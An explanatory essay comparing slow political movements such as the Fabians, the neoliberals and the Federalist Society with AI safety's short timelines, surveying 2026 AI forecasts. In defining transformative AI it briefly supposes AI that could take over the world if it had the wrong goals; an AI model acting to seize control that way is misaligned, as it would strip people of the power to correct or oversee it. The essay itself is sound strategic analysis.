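# Do decades-long movement strategies fit AI safety's short timelines?

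## What is a patient movement strategy, and why might it not suit AI safety?

A patient movement strategy is a plan to change policy over decades by developing ideas, training people and building institutions before political power is within reach. Its followers write books and open research institutes while the current government ignores them, and they expect a later generation to hold the offices that matter. Several successful political movements of the last 150 years worked roughly like this. Many people who worry about advanced AI admire these movements, but many of those admirers also think the important decisions about AI will be made within ten years, so a plan that takes forty years may not help them.

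The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, is a good example of the strategy. Kerry Vaughan recounts its history in *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* (2016), written for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Antony Fisher asked the economist Friedrich Hayek whether he should go into politics. Hayek told him to reach teachers and writers first, because politicians would follow them. Fisher started a factory chicken farming business instead, and once it made a profit he set up the institute, which Vaughan dates to 1955. Margaret Thatcher, who carried Hayek's ideas into government, became prime minister twenty-four years later.

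AI safety is a loose movement by comparison. It includes researchers who study how to keep powerful systems under human control, policy organisations that draft rules and brief officials, funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and campaigners. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes protests demanding that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does too. It is debatable whether all this counts as a movement. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks of a movement as people who commit to vague ideas and specific asks, and who judge their success by the asks. Leicht doubts that AI safety has ideas or asks that could hold an audience in that way. But the Fabians were hardly a mass movement either, so the looser sense of the word is enough for comparing the two.

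AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. They work best as probability distributions, since a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is. Someone who gives a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2038 and 80% by 2060 has stated a timeline. (Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Forecasters define it differently, so their dates are not always about the same event.)

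The deadline is the point after which people outside the AI projects can no longer change the outcome. Suppose that in 2030 a company hands most of its research to its AI systems, and by 2031 no regulator can follow what the company is doing. A law student who hoped to write AI regulation would have until 2031, even if the economy looked much the same until 2035. The deadline can also fall after transformative AI, if governments keep enough power to correct a bad start.

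Lead time is the number of years between starting a piece of work and its first useful effect. Say a university opens a master's course in AI policy in 2027, the first class graduates in 2029, and in 2032 one graduate fixes a badly drafted clause in a bill. The course has a lead time of five years, even if the graduate has more influence later.

### The precedents

The Fabian Society, a group of British intellectuals who wanted socialism through gradual reform, began in 1884. The Labour Party, which the Fabians helped shape, won its first parliamentary majority sixty-one years later, in 1945. Hayek convened the first meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of free-market scholars, in 1947, and Thatcher took office thirty-two years later, in 1979. Conservative American law students founded the Federalist Society in 1982 and waited forty years for the Supreme Court's 2022 decisions, including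 the one that ended the constitutional right to abortion.

These spans depend on which dates one picks. Vaughan dates the neoliberal movement from a Paris conference in 1938, which gives a span of about forty years, and describes that as a relatively short time to win influence. That seems fair compared with most changes in what economists believe, and forty years looks slow only when compared with AI forecasts.

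### Who proposed them as models

Vaughan picked the neoliberals because they succeeded and seemed to have planned their success. Most social movements, Vaughan argues, form around some event, whereas Hayek and his allies wrote down a strategy and then followed it. Without endorsing their policies, Vaughan draws three main suggestions for effective altruists from their example. They should take academic standing seriously as a source of power, alongside the more tangible aims of money, recruits and attention. They should consider describing the good world they want, as Hayek thought the socialists had done to great effect. And they should develop intellectual talent in general, not only in people existing organisations want to hire.

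These rest on a tactic that Vaughan calls "vigilant patience". Patience means staying out of party politics, refusing to serve special interests, and spending years on scholarship before asking for anything. Vigilance means having a worked-out policy ready for when events discredit the old one. Vaughan quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who said the job of thinkers is "to keep options open, to have available alternatives". The prevailing theory had more or less ruled out high inflation and high unemployment occurring together, and when they did in the 1970s, the neoliberals had an alternative ready.

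Vaughan warns that successful movements rewrite their own histories, that tactics from the 1940s may fail today, and that readers should test the ideas by argument instead of trusting the precedent. The essay also gives luck a large role, and suggests that the movement's business supporters distorted its principles and that its faith in markets went beyond the evidence. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, the community's main discussion site, disagreed about the essay. One said it had greatly influenced their thinking about building the community. Another thought it greatly overstated Hayek's importance, and that neoliberalism grew more like one of his spontaneous orders than like the execution of his plan. If the second reader is right, the movement offers less of a strategy to copy than the essay implies.

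*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for Open Philanthropy, is more directly linked to AI safety. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI as it looked in mid-2016, and partly because good sources existed. So a major funder was studying this history with AI in mind a decade ago. Muehlhauser found that the obvious ways of growing a field (fellowships, conferences, professorships, student clubs) often work, and called neoliberalism a victory for "decades-long investment" in a set of ideas. In the conservative legal movement, a 1980 report similarly advised donors to prefer the long intellectual struggle to quick, measurable gains, and many eventually did.

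Muehlhauser cautioned that the biggest single reason the neoliberals won may be that their proposals happened to benefit large companies and rich individuals, who paid to spread them. A movement whose ideas don't enrich anyone in particular might follow the same steps and achieve much less. Muehlhauser also said that these two case studies were quick and impressionistic, so they are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for proving that the method works.

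A later forum post, *How To Increase The Impact Of The EA Community (II)*, starts with the Fabian Society's 1887 programme, which called for votes for all adults, salaries for members of parliament, an eight-hour day and free school meals. Those demands were fringe then and are unremarkable now, and the post gives the Fabians much of the credit. It attributes their success to talented people, careful research and what they called permeation, which meant getting their ideas to ministers, officials and other influential people in any party.

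The post then makes recommendations that it acknowledges are modest. It suggests that effective altruists invite more famous speakers to their conferences and hold international retreats. Most importantly, it recommends that they practise permeation by cultivating contacts in governments, which is expected to take years of dedicated effort. Consistent with the patient view, the post also argues that the Center for Effective Aid Policy closed too soon, and that its work was sound and would have produced lasting results with more money and time.

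One commenter was unconvinced that the Fabians had caused much of this, pointing out that influential members and an admiring quotation from one of them show that people liked the society, not that it changed policy. The post does have somewhat better evidence in the Fabians' contributions to the Labour Party's 1918 constitution and to the Education Act of 1902, which a Conservative government passed. But contributing to two documents doesn't make the Fabians responsible for modern democracy, and the commenter's doubt about that larger claim seems right.

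Other writers have also looked to past movements for models. *The Fabian Society was weirdly similar to the EA movement* observes that the Fabians had already founded a new university, the London School of Economics, which was a kind of project effective altruists were discussing. *EA is not religious enough* favors the Quakers as a model and suggests that the policy victories of past movements could provide blueprints. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman brought such proposals to a mass audience in the BBC's 2025 Reith Lectures. In the last lecture, according to the Corporations and Society Initiative's *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, he warned Silicon Valley of a public backlash as fierce as the temperance crusade against alcohol. Bregman had also praised the Fabians as a "Conspiracy of Decency", which drew a hostile review from History Reclaimed. The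 reviewer pointed out that many leading Fabians were enthusiastic eugenicists, and that Sidney and Beatrice Webb published a book praising Stalin's Soviet Union after visiting it.

Most of this advice addressed effective altruism as a whole or the public, but some writers have given it to AI safety in particular. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues for a "long game" of building capable organisations and patiently forming relationships with those in power, and warns that panic is a poor strategy. In 2023, Erik Hoel drew on the same climate movement to recommend "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Because the same precedent has led to opposing advice, it can't settle on its own how patient AI safety should be.

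### The argument against the fit

Some people who have done slow movement work doubt there is time for it. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by someone who has campaigned for economic equality and lower emissions, calls the fight against governments and corporations slow going at best and adds, "We likely do not have time for slow going." *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* makes a similar case against quiet policy work. It argues that the cleverest policy that could pass under present political constraints would stop AI about as well as a spiderweb stops a Boeing 747, so those constraints have to change soon.

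Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The precedents needed decades to get from their founding to political power.
2. The decisive choices about AI may come within one decade.
3. More money and more people cannot shorten the delay much.
4. Therefore a patient movement strategy for AI safety pays off too late.

The third premise is that much of the work is serial, meaning that its steps must follow one another. If a rich enough donor could buy forty years of movement-building in eight, the first two premises would be no reason for despair. But a student has to finish a degree before teaching, and has to teach for some years before any former pupils are running departments. Doubling the number of students does not make any of them graduate sooner. Vaughan opens with a passage in which John Maynard Keynes makes a similar point, that few people take up new theories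 after the age of twenty-five or thirty, so the ideas that officials apply are rarely the newest. The subtitle of the neoliberals' own account of their methods, which Vaughan relies on heavily, includes the phrase "why there are no shortcuts".

A patient strategy works only if its results arrive before the deadline. With a start in 2026 and the shortest of the three delays, Mont Pelerin's thirty-two years, the results would arrive in 2058. If the deadline is 2036, that is twenty-two years too late. Because nobody knows the deadline, and the second premise is only about what may happen, the conclusion should be stated as a probability. A person who thinks there is a 15% chance that the deadline falls after 2058 should think there is at most a 15% chance that a movement on this schedule, started now, gets results in time.

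The argument also needs two assumptions that its premises leave out. One is that AI safety starts from zero, so that *s* is the present year. If *s* were 2000 instead, the same thirty-two years would end in 2032, four years before the 2036 deadline. How many of the years since 2000 should count depends on what the field did in them.

The other assumption is that only complete success counts. The figures of thirty-two, forty and sixty-one years all run from a founding to something like victory, meaning a government or a majority on the highest court. Lead time, as defined above, runs only to the first useful effect, but the argument uses the time to victory instead. The Fabians were claiming some credit for the Education Act eighteen years after they began, when they had no government of their own. Whether to use eighteen years or sixty-one depends on whether one thinks a single better law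 could matter a great deal or that anything short of a government is worthless.

AI differs from the older causes in several ways, most plainly in how little time there may be. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a writer who has spent a career on climate change, says that some AI risks may move much faster than the climate does, which could leave the people working on them less time to learn. The technology also keeps changing. The older movements could keep a fairly steady set of demands while they waited for a slow political realignment, but Leicht argues that AI safety will have to keep revising what it asks for. Finally, the older movements had to shift a whole political system of parties, courts, officials and voters, while a few firms make many of the choices about how the most capable AI systems get built.

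## Why did earlier ideas movements take thirty to sixty years?

The Fabians, the neoliberals and the conservative lawyers were slow mostly because people take decades to reach senior posts, and because governments rarely abandon a policy until some event discredits it. More money would have done little to shorten either delay, but it would have helped more with the movements' other work of developing a doctrine, founding institutions, and persuading journalists and politicians.

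The table gives rough dates for each of these stages. The stages overlapped, so their lengths don't add up to the totals in the last row.

| Stage | Fabians | Mont Pelerin network | Federalist Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a doctrine | 1884 to the programme of 1887 | 1938 (Paris meeting) to 1962 (*Capitalism and Freedom*) | 1982 (statement of principles), drawing on older conservative thought |
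| Training and promoting people | From 1895, at the London School of Economics | 1947 to the 1970s | 1982 to the 2010s |
| Founding institutions | Society 1884, London School of Economics 1895 | Society 1947, Institute of Economic Affairs 1955 | Conservative law firms from the 1970s, Society 1982 |
| Persuading journalists and politicians | Education Act 1902, Labour constitution 1918 | Mainly the 1970s | The Reagan administration, 1981 to 1989 |
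| Opening | The two world wars | Inflation of the 1970s | Three Supreme Court appointments, 2017 to 2020 |
| Founding to victory | 1884 to 1945: 61 years | 1947 to 1979: 32 years | 1982 to 2022: 40 years |

The openings in the Fabian and Mont Pelerin columns follow *The Tide in the Affairs of Men* (Friedman and Friedman, 1989). This isn't a neutral history, because Milton and Rose Friedman helped lead the neoliberals and disliked what the Fabians had achieved. The three cases also aren't independent. According to the book chapter *The 1940s*, Hayek looked to the British Fabians and the American progressives when he designed his own strategy, so the neoliberals may have been slow partly because they copied a slow plan.

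### Working out a doctrine

The Fabians had a programme within three years. The founders of the Federalist Society relied on one sentence, which Hollis-Brusky (2015) analyses clause by clause in *Understanding Federalist Society Network Influence*: the state exists to preserve freedom, the separation of powers is central to the Constitution, and judges should say what the law is, not what it should be. The founders could be brief because conservatives had already worked on these ideas for years. *Conservative Lawyers and "Public Interest Law"* (2005) traces the wider effort to build conservative institutions back to around Barry Goldwater's failed presidential campaign of 1964. Counting from then, the legal movement took fifty-eight years.

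The neoliberals took longer to develop their doctrine. The 1938 Paris meeting had already produced an agenda, according to City Journal's review of a critical history of the Mont Pelerin Society. (City Journal's publisher, the Manhattan Institute, is a think tank in the same movement.) The participants wanted prices to steer the economy within a legal framework maintained by the state, and they accepted taxes and some intervention. The war delayed a second meeting until 1947. By 1951 Milton Friedman had sketched a programme of competition, stable money and direct help for the poor, and in 1962 he published a full version in *Capitalism and Freedom*.

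Some of this work had to be done in sequence, because economists had to read and attack each other's arguments before they could improve them. More funding could have sped up other parts, since more economists could have worked on housing, trade and money at the same time, and the scholars needed private donors even to meet. They also disagreed about how much the state should do, and at the first meeting they couldn't agree on a name, so they used the name of the village. It's hard to see how more funding would have settled the disagreement about the state.

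Legal doctrine takes even longer to change because judges must justify their rulings in writing to other lawyers, so they can't easily use an argument that the profession finds ridiculous. Hollis-Brusky quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who said that an argument moves faster from "positively loony" to "positively thinkable" when powerful people are willing to make it. The conservative lawyers' main doctrine was originalism, the view that judges should read the Constitution as people understood it when they adopted it. Its acceptance therefore depended on how quickly its believers got promoted to powerful positions.

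### Training and promoting a generation

In *Neo-Liberalism and its Prospects* (1951), Friedman explained the generational delay with an idea from the British constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey. Dicey argued that people make laws according to the philosophy they absorbed when young, so policy may trail opinion by twenty years or more. He thought English opinion had turned away from individualism between 1870 and 1890, while economic legislation changed much only after 1900. Friedman expected the same delay for his own side, and wrote that a new current of opinion could hardly affect the legislators of his own day but would guide the next generation's. Thatcher took office twenty-eight years later. Friedman's account was a forecast, so it is better evidence than most of what the winners said afterwards.

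The delay is clearest in law. A student who was twenty-four when the Federalist Society began was sixty-four when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. To reach the Court, that student had to finish a degree, practise or teach, perhaps serve on a lower court, and then hope a seat came free under a friendly president. Having more students would have improved the pool of candidates but would not have produced them sooner. By the time Hollis-Brusky wrote, the Society had more than 40,000 members, about 10,000 of them students, and one co-founder, David McIntosh, still spoke of needing fifty years to see what its two generations of lawyers would do.

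Still, the Society had its first useful effect in much less than forty years. HistPhil's *History of Philanthropy and Conservatism* (2018) describes veterans of conservative legal groups arguing with more traditional Republican lawyers inside the Reagan administration. The political scientist Steven Teles, in *Transformative Bureaucracy* (2009), found that Reagan's Justice Department invested in originalism, in the movement's people and especially in the Federalist Society. This investment was strongest under Edwin Meese, who became attorney general three years after the Society's founding. A friendly government can make a young organisation grow much faster than it would if it had to wait for its members to become senior.

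The generational explanation has another weakness, which shows up in the Friedmans' own dates. They give one year for each turn in opinion and a later year for the turn in policy, and the gaps between them vary enormously:

| Turn | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Towards free markets, after Adam Smith | 1776 to 1820: 44 years | 1776 to 1840: 64 years |
| Towards collectivism | 1883 to 1900: 17 years | 1885 to 1930: 45 years |
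| Back towards free markets | 1950 to 1978: 28 years | 1970 to 1980: 10 years |

The Friedmans warn that these dates are very rough and could easily move by a decade. But if generational turnover had set the pace, we would expect the gaps to be roughly similar in length. They range from ten to sixty-four years, which suggests that events also mattered a great deal.

### Founding institutions

A rich donor can found a think tank in a year. The free-market side had few think tanks for a long time because it had few donors and allies. Friedman and Friedman report a talk in which Ed Feulner, president of the Heritage Foundation, could name only four American think tanks of this kind from three decades earlier, but a long list of new ones. Nothing about these organisations required the later ones to wait for the earlier ones to mature.

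The conservative lawyers lost time instead because their early organisations weren't very good. The Claremont Review of Books quotes a description of the movement as "outsmarted and undermanned in the 1970s". That description refers to the movement in Teles's book, which covers two generations of conservative law firms. As Muehlhauser noted, the movement's funders criticised their own strategy, changed course and then succeeded. The delay came from a mistake, so a later movement could in principle avoid it by reading the history.

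Institutions can also spread quickly when nobody powerful blocks them. Muehlhauser describes the rise of bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, whose first major American institute opened in 1969. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Foundations paid for much of the early work, but Muehlhauser thinks they were lucky because the American medical profession had neglected the subject.

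In Europe, according to the history that Muehlhauser quotes, medical societies had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists remained second-tier figures. The new technologies raised the same moral questions on both continents, so the difference suggests that the strength of the incumbents matters at least as much as the time needed to train people. The Fabians, the neoliberals and the conservative lawyers all faced strong incumbents.

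### Persuading journalists and politicians

Reviews of the Friedmans' two popular books give a rough measure of how much press opinion changed. *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) eventually sold more than 400,000 copies, but no popular American periodical reviewed it when it came out. *Free to Choose* (1980) argued for the same policies, and every major publication reviewed it. The Friedmans had become famous in the meantime, so the reviews don't measure opinion alone.

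British politicians came round mostly in the 1970s. An essay from the Hoover Institution recounts that Thatcher, by then leader of the Conservative Party, visited Hayek privately at the Institute of Economic Affairs. In 1976 her colleague Keith Joseph gave a lecture arguing that controlling the money supply would reduce inflation but wouldn't fix the economy's other problems. The institute had been publishing for about twenty years by then, and politicians' need for its arguments had changed more than the arguments themselves.

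Persuasion can go much faster when a party is about to take power and already partly agrees. Econlib, a free-market economics site, describes how the Hewlett Foundation tried to copy the neoliberals in order to replace their ideas. Hewlett supported a special issue of the journal *Democracy* in spring 2019, as part of a programme that spent about $60 million. Less than two years later, several contributors were taking up posts in the Biden administration, including on its economic and national security councils.

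Econlib contrasts this with the Mont Pelerin Society, which needed more than thirty years to meet friendly politicians, and whose leading thinkers mostly stayed out of government. But the Hewlett group started with people who already ran think tanks and whose party was within reach of the White House. Getting appointed is also easier than changing policy for a generation, which the Mont Pelerin Society's admirers credit it with doing. Econlib doubts that it did, and argues that its members mostly wanted to discuss their ideas with one another. If so, the Society had less of a plan than people suppose, and not all of the thirty years was a delay in carrying it out.

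### Waiting for an opening

A policy window is a short period, often after a crisis or an election, when a change that was politically impossible becomes possible. Friedman was describing such periods when he wrote, in the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, that only a crisis produces real change, and that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around".

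The inflation crisis of the 1970s helped the neoliberals. It discredited the prevailing economic theory, and it also pushed people into higher tax brackets without making them richer, which according to the Friedmans turned many of them against big government. As late as 1971, according to Resilience's *How the neoliberals won* (2026), Richard Nixon could say that "we are all Keynesians now", but Thatcher won eight years later.

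By 1962 the neoliberals had a book-length programme and a working think tank in London, so they spent at most seventeen of the thirty-two years, just over half, waiting for an opening. They also used those seventeen years to recruit students and win over journalists, so the time spent only waiting was shorter. If the inflation had come in 1952, they would have had Friedman's sketch, very few think tanks and hardly anyone in a position to act on that sketch.

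The American socialists never came close to power, but other parties carried out much of their programme. Their presidential candidate, Norman Thomas, received less than 1% of the vote in 1928 and about 2% in 1932. Friedman and Friedman claim that almost every economic proposal in the party's 1928 platform had become law by 1980. They credit the Great Depression, which led the public to blame private enterprise and accept what intellectuals had been proposing for years.

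The Friedmans conjecture that experience did more than books to change people's minds. If they are right, the neoliberals' work influenced what governments did after the crisis but had little effect on when the crisis came. Preparation still mattered a lot. Resilience reports that the Heritage Foundation gave Reagan a thousand-page manual of proposals when he took office in 1981, and that by one estimate his administration adopted 775 of them. It would presumably have adopted some of them without the manual.

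Movements can also miss an opening. According to the Cato Institute's description of Teles's book, conservatives won elections from the 1970s onwards but found they couldn't easily reverse liberal victories in the law. Somin (2009) explains in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* that legal change needs trained advocates, law firms and judges as well as voters who want it. Conservatives in the 1970s didn't have enough lawyers to make use of their support among voters.

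### The landmine campaign took five years

The campaign to ban antipersonnel landmines is a counterexample to the claim that changing policy takes decades. Six organisations launched it in October 1992, and governments signed a treaty in December 1997. The main source here is *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999). Williams coordinated the campaign and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with it, so she had strong reasons to judge it favourably.

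The campaign could skip most of the stages in the table. It needed no new doctrine, because it had one demand, a complete ban, and a simple argument for it. ICBL-CMC's *Why the ban on landmines* argues that a mine can't tell a soldier's footstep from a civilian's. The campaign didn't have to train a generation, since the relief and human rights groups that joined already employed people who dealt with the injuries. It also didn't build a large institution. It had no central office, and by the time Williams was writing, it had grown into a loose coalition of more than 1,200 organisations in 80 countries. The political opening had also come before the campaign began, because the end of the Cold War had left smaller states freer to act without the superpowers.

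Willing governments then turned the campaigners' demand into a treaty. In spring 1996 the campaigners met sympathetic states in Geneva, where a conference was reviewing an older treaty that had failed to control mines. Canada offered to host a further meeting that October, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the others to negotiate a ban within a year. Williams recalls that even the friendly governments were horrified, but they had already said in public that they wanted a ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo without requiring everyone to agree, which stopped any one country from weakening it. Williams counts 121 governments at the signing, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* gives 122.

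The campaign didn't win over the largest military powers. The United States, Russia, China and India are among the 35 states that remain outside the treaty, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Their absence has since damaged the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia, and were the first countries to do so. Yeni Şafak's *Landmines, war remnants kill or injure nearly 7,000 in 2025* (2026) adds that Finland and Poland are preparing to make mines again, and that Ukraine has used them while still a party to the treaty. Still, five years of work produced a treaty that binds 162 countries today.

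An AI treaty with the same gaps would achieve much less, since many of the companies that train the most capable models are in the United States and China. So the landmine case shows that a narrow demand can succeed quickly among states that are already willing, but persuading the states that matter most is harder.

### Which parts could go faster?

All these durations, including the five years, come from movements that succeeded, so they may be a poor guide to how long a typical movement takes or whether it succeeds.

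A movement can't get results until it is ready to act and has an opening. Speeding up one of these helps only if it is the one causing the delay. If the neoliberals were ready in 1962 and their opening came in 1979, a donor who made them ready by 1955 would not have brought results in Britain any sooner. The conservative legal movement, by contrast, already had election victories to use in the 1970s, so a better supply of lawyers could have brought results sooner. Openings also close, so a movement that is late may have to wait for another one.

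Money can speed up institution-building more easily than the other things that determine *P*. A movement can develop doctrine faster if more people work on separate parts of it, or if its demands are narrow enough to need little theory. Persuasion depends more on whether a friendly party is close to power. Training is harder to shorten, but a movement can recruit people in mid-career instead of waiting for students to gain experience, as the Hewlett programme did with people who already ran organisations. That works only where enough senior people are willing to join. In 1982, for example, no donor could have recruited a whole cohort of originalist judges with twenty years on the bench.

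## How much time does AI safety have?

Nobody knows, and forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. One group expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. A large panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI. The dates differ partly because the two groups are forecasting different events and partly because they really disagree.

### The main forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), the group forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly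 because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected.

In August the AI Futures Project added a simpler method, based on how much faster engineers work with AI's help. Kokotajlo guessed that they worked twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human engineers once AI made them about twenty times as fast. On those guesses, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. A company could then do without human engineers by spring 2028, or by early 2030 if the doubling time is ten months. Kokotajlo based the five months partly on surveys of staff at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and thinks those staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

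The group's dates jumped in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI.

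Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

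That is a lot to base on one report, which the forecasters acknowledge was their biggest single source. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. The surprise is a good reason to expect AI sooner, but it is also a reason to trust the model less.

The report has its own weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat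 superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the short forecasts are badly wrong. He says benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks with clear right answers, and he relies instead on internal data from OpenAI and Google about real work. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implied. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, the only company METR examined. Naam and METR could both be right, since a model can improve quickly on benchmarks while remaining unreliable in messy work.

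In October 2026, the median forecast for the first "general AI system" on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Metaculus also has a question about an easier threshold, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In late 2024, the median for that question was December 2026. By June 2026 it had moved later, to June 2028, and by October it had moved earlier, to September 2027.

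*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong records), reports much later dates. It counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it is commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

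The survey closed in May, six months before METR's report, and there were already signs that the panel was too cautious about benchmarks. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This doesn't show that the 2050 forecast is wrong, because getting better at software tasks is a long way from outperforming good professionals in every office job.

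The philosopher Toby Ord takes a position between these groups in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He forecasts when there will be AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

### Why a median hides what a planner needs

A planner needs to know how likely a project is to produce results in time, and a median gives that probability only for projects that finish in the median year. Suppose two people both give a median of 2038, but one is nearly certain that AI will arrive between 2035 and 2041, while the other shares Ord's distribution. The first should be confident that a five-year project will finish in time and that a twenty-year project won't. The second should give the five-year project about an 80% chance and the twenty-year project somewhere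 between 10% and 50%.

Ord demonstrates the problem with a forecast that Kokotajlo had made before the November update, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median was 2030, but its chances were spread over several American presidential terms:

| When the AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| The current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| The next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
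| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A policymaker who heard only "2030" would probably prepare for AI to arrive during the next term. That guess would be wrong almost two times in three, and it would leave the policymaker unprepared for AI that came sooner or much later. Ord adds that most people hear "four years" as "between three and five years", whereas Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AI would arrive within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than twenty-five.

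Ord also argues that everyone, even people confident in their own analysis, should have a broad distribution, because well-informed people from different fields disagree. A narrow forecast implies that almost none of them understands the question better than the forecaster. Individual experts are also unsure. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their distributions overlapped a lot, although their medians were very different. Kokotajlo then moved his forecast later, and Erdil moved his earlier.

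Averaging experts' views doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because experts can be wrong together. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found none of their forecasts especially reliable. That unreliability is hardly a reason to be more certain than the experts are.

The probability left after a given number of years is the chance that the event still hasn't happened by then, counting from the date of each forecast. Many of the entries are ranges because the sources give only some points on each curve.

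| Forecast | Event | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 20–40% | under 20% | under 20% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI system | 25–50% | about 25% | under 25% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 37–50% | 24–37% | about 10% |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | about 80% | 50–80% | 10–50% |
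| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, in the judgement of most of the panel | over 80% | over 80% | 40–60% |

For the last row, the experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039, and so an 80% chance that it doesn't. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two questions. Brendan Halstead's row comes from the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, in which he gave the automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He lowered these from his model's figures, which he thought were overconfident.

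Halstead's and Kokotajlo's rows are now out of date. In November, they and their co-authors put the probability of expert-level AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, whereas Kokotajlo's earlier distribution had only 28% by January 2029. The probability they give to AI safety still having time must have fallen, especially for the first few years.

The thirty-year column is the closest to the movements described earlier, the shortest of which, the Mont Pelerin Society's, took thirty-two years. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, a movement on that schedule has roughly a 50% chance of finishing before AGI. Someone who held even Kokotajlo's older view would put the chance at about 10%.

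### "Long" timelines have become short

Ord credits Helen Toner, a writer on AI policy, with noticing that "short" and "long" timelines have changed meaning. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, people with short timelines expected AGI in ten to twenty years and argued that preparation should start early because it might take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years and thought it was too early to work on controlling it. Now people with short timelines expect AGI within about five years, and many of those who had long timelines expect it in ten or twenty. Ord's example of a long timeline is Erdil's median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

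So a sceptic of short timelines today may still give a date that would have alarmed people a few years ago. Not all forecasts have shortened, though. The median forecast among the institute's experts is still twenty-four years away, and Kokotajlo's and Metaculus's forecasts both moved later for a while. A planner shouldn't assume that timelines will keep getting shorter just because they mostly have so far.

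### The deadline is a separate date

These are all forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Outsiders who want to influence the outcome care more about when they will lose the power to change it. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes the arrival of particular capabilities from a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer matter in practice. Outsiders could lose their influence even earlier, while people inside the companies can still affect the outcome.

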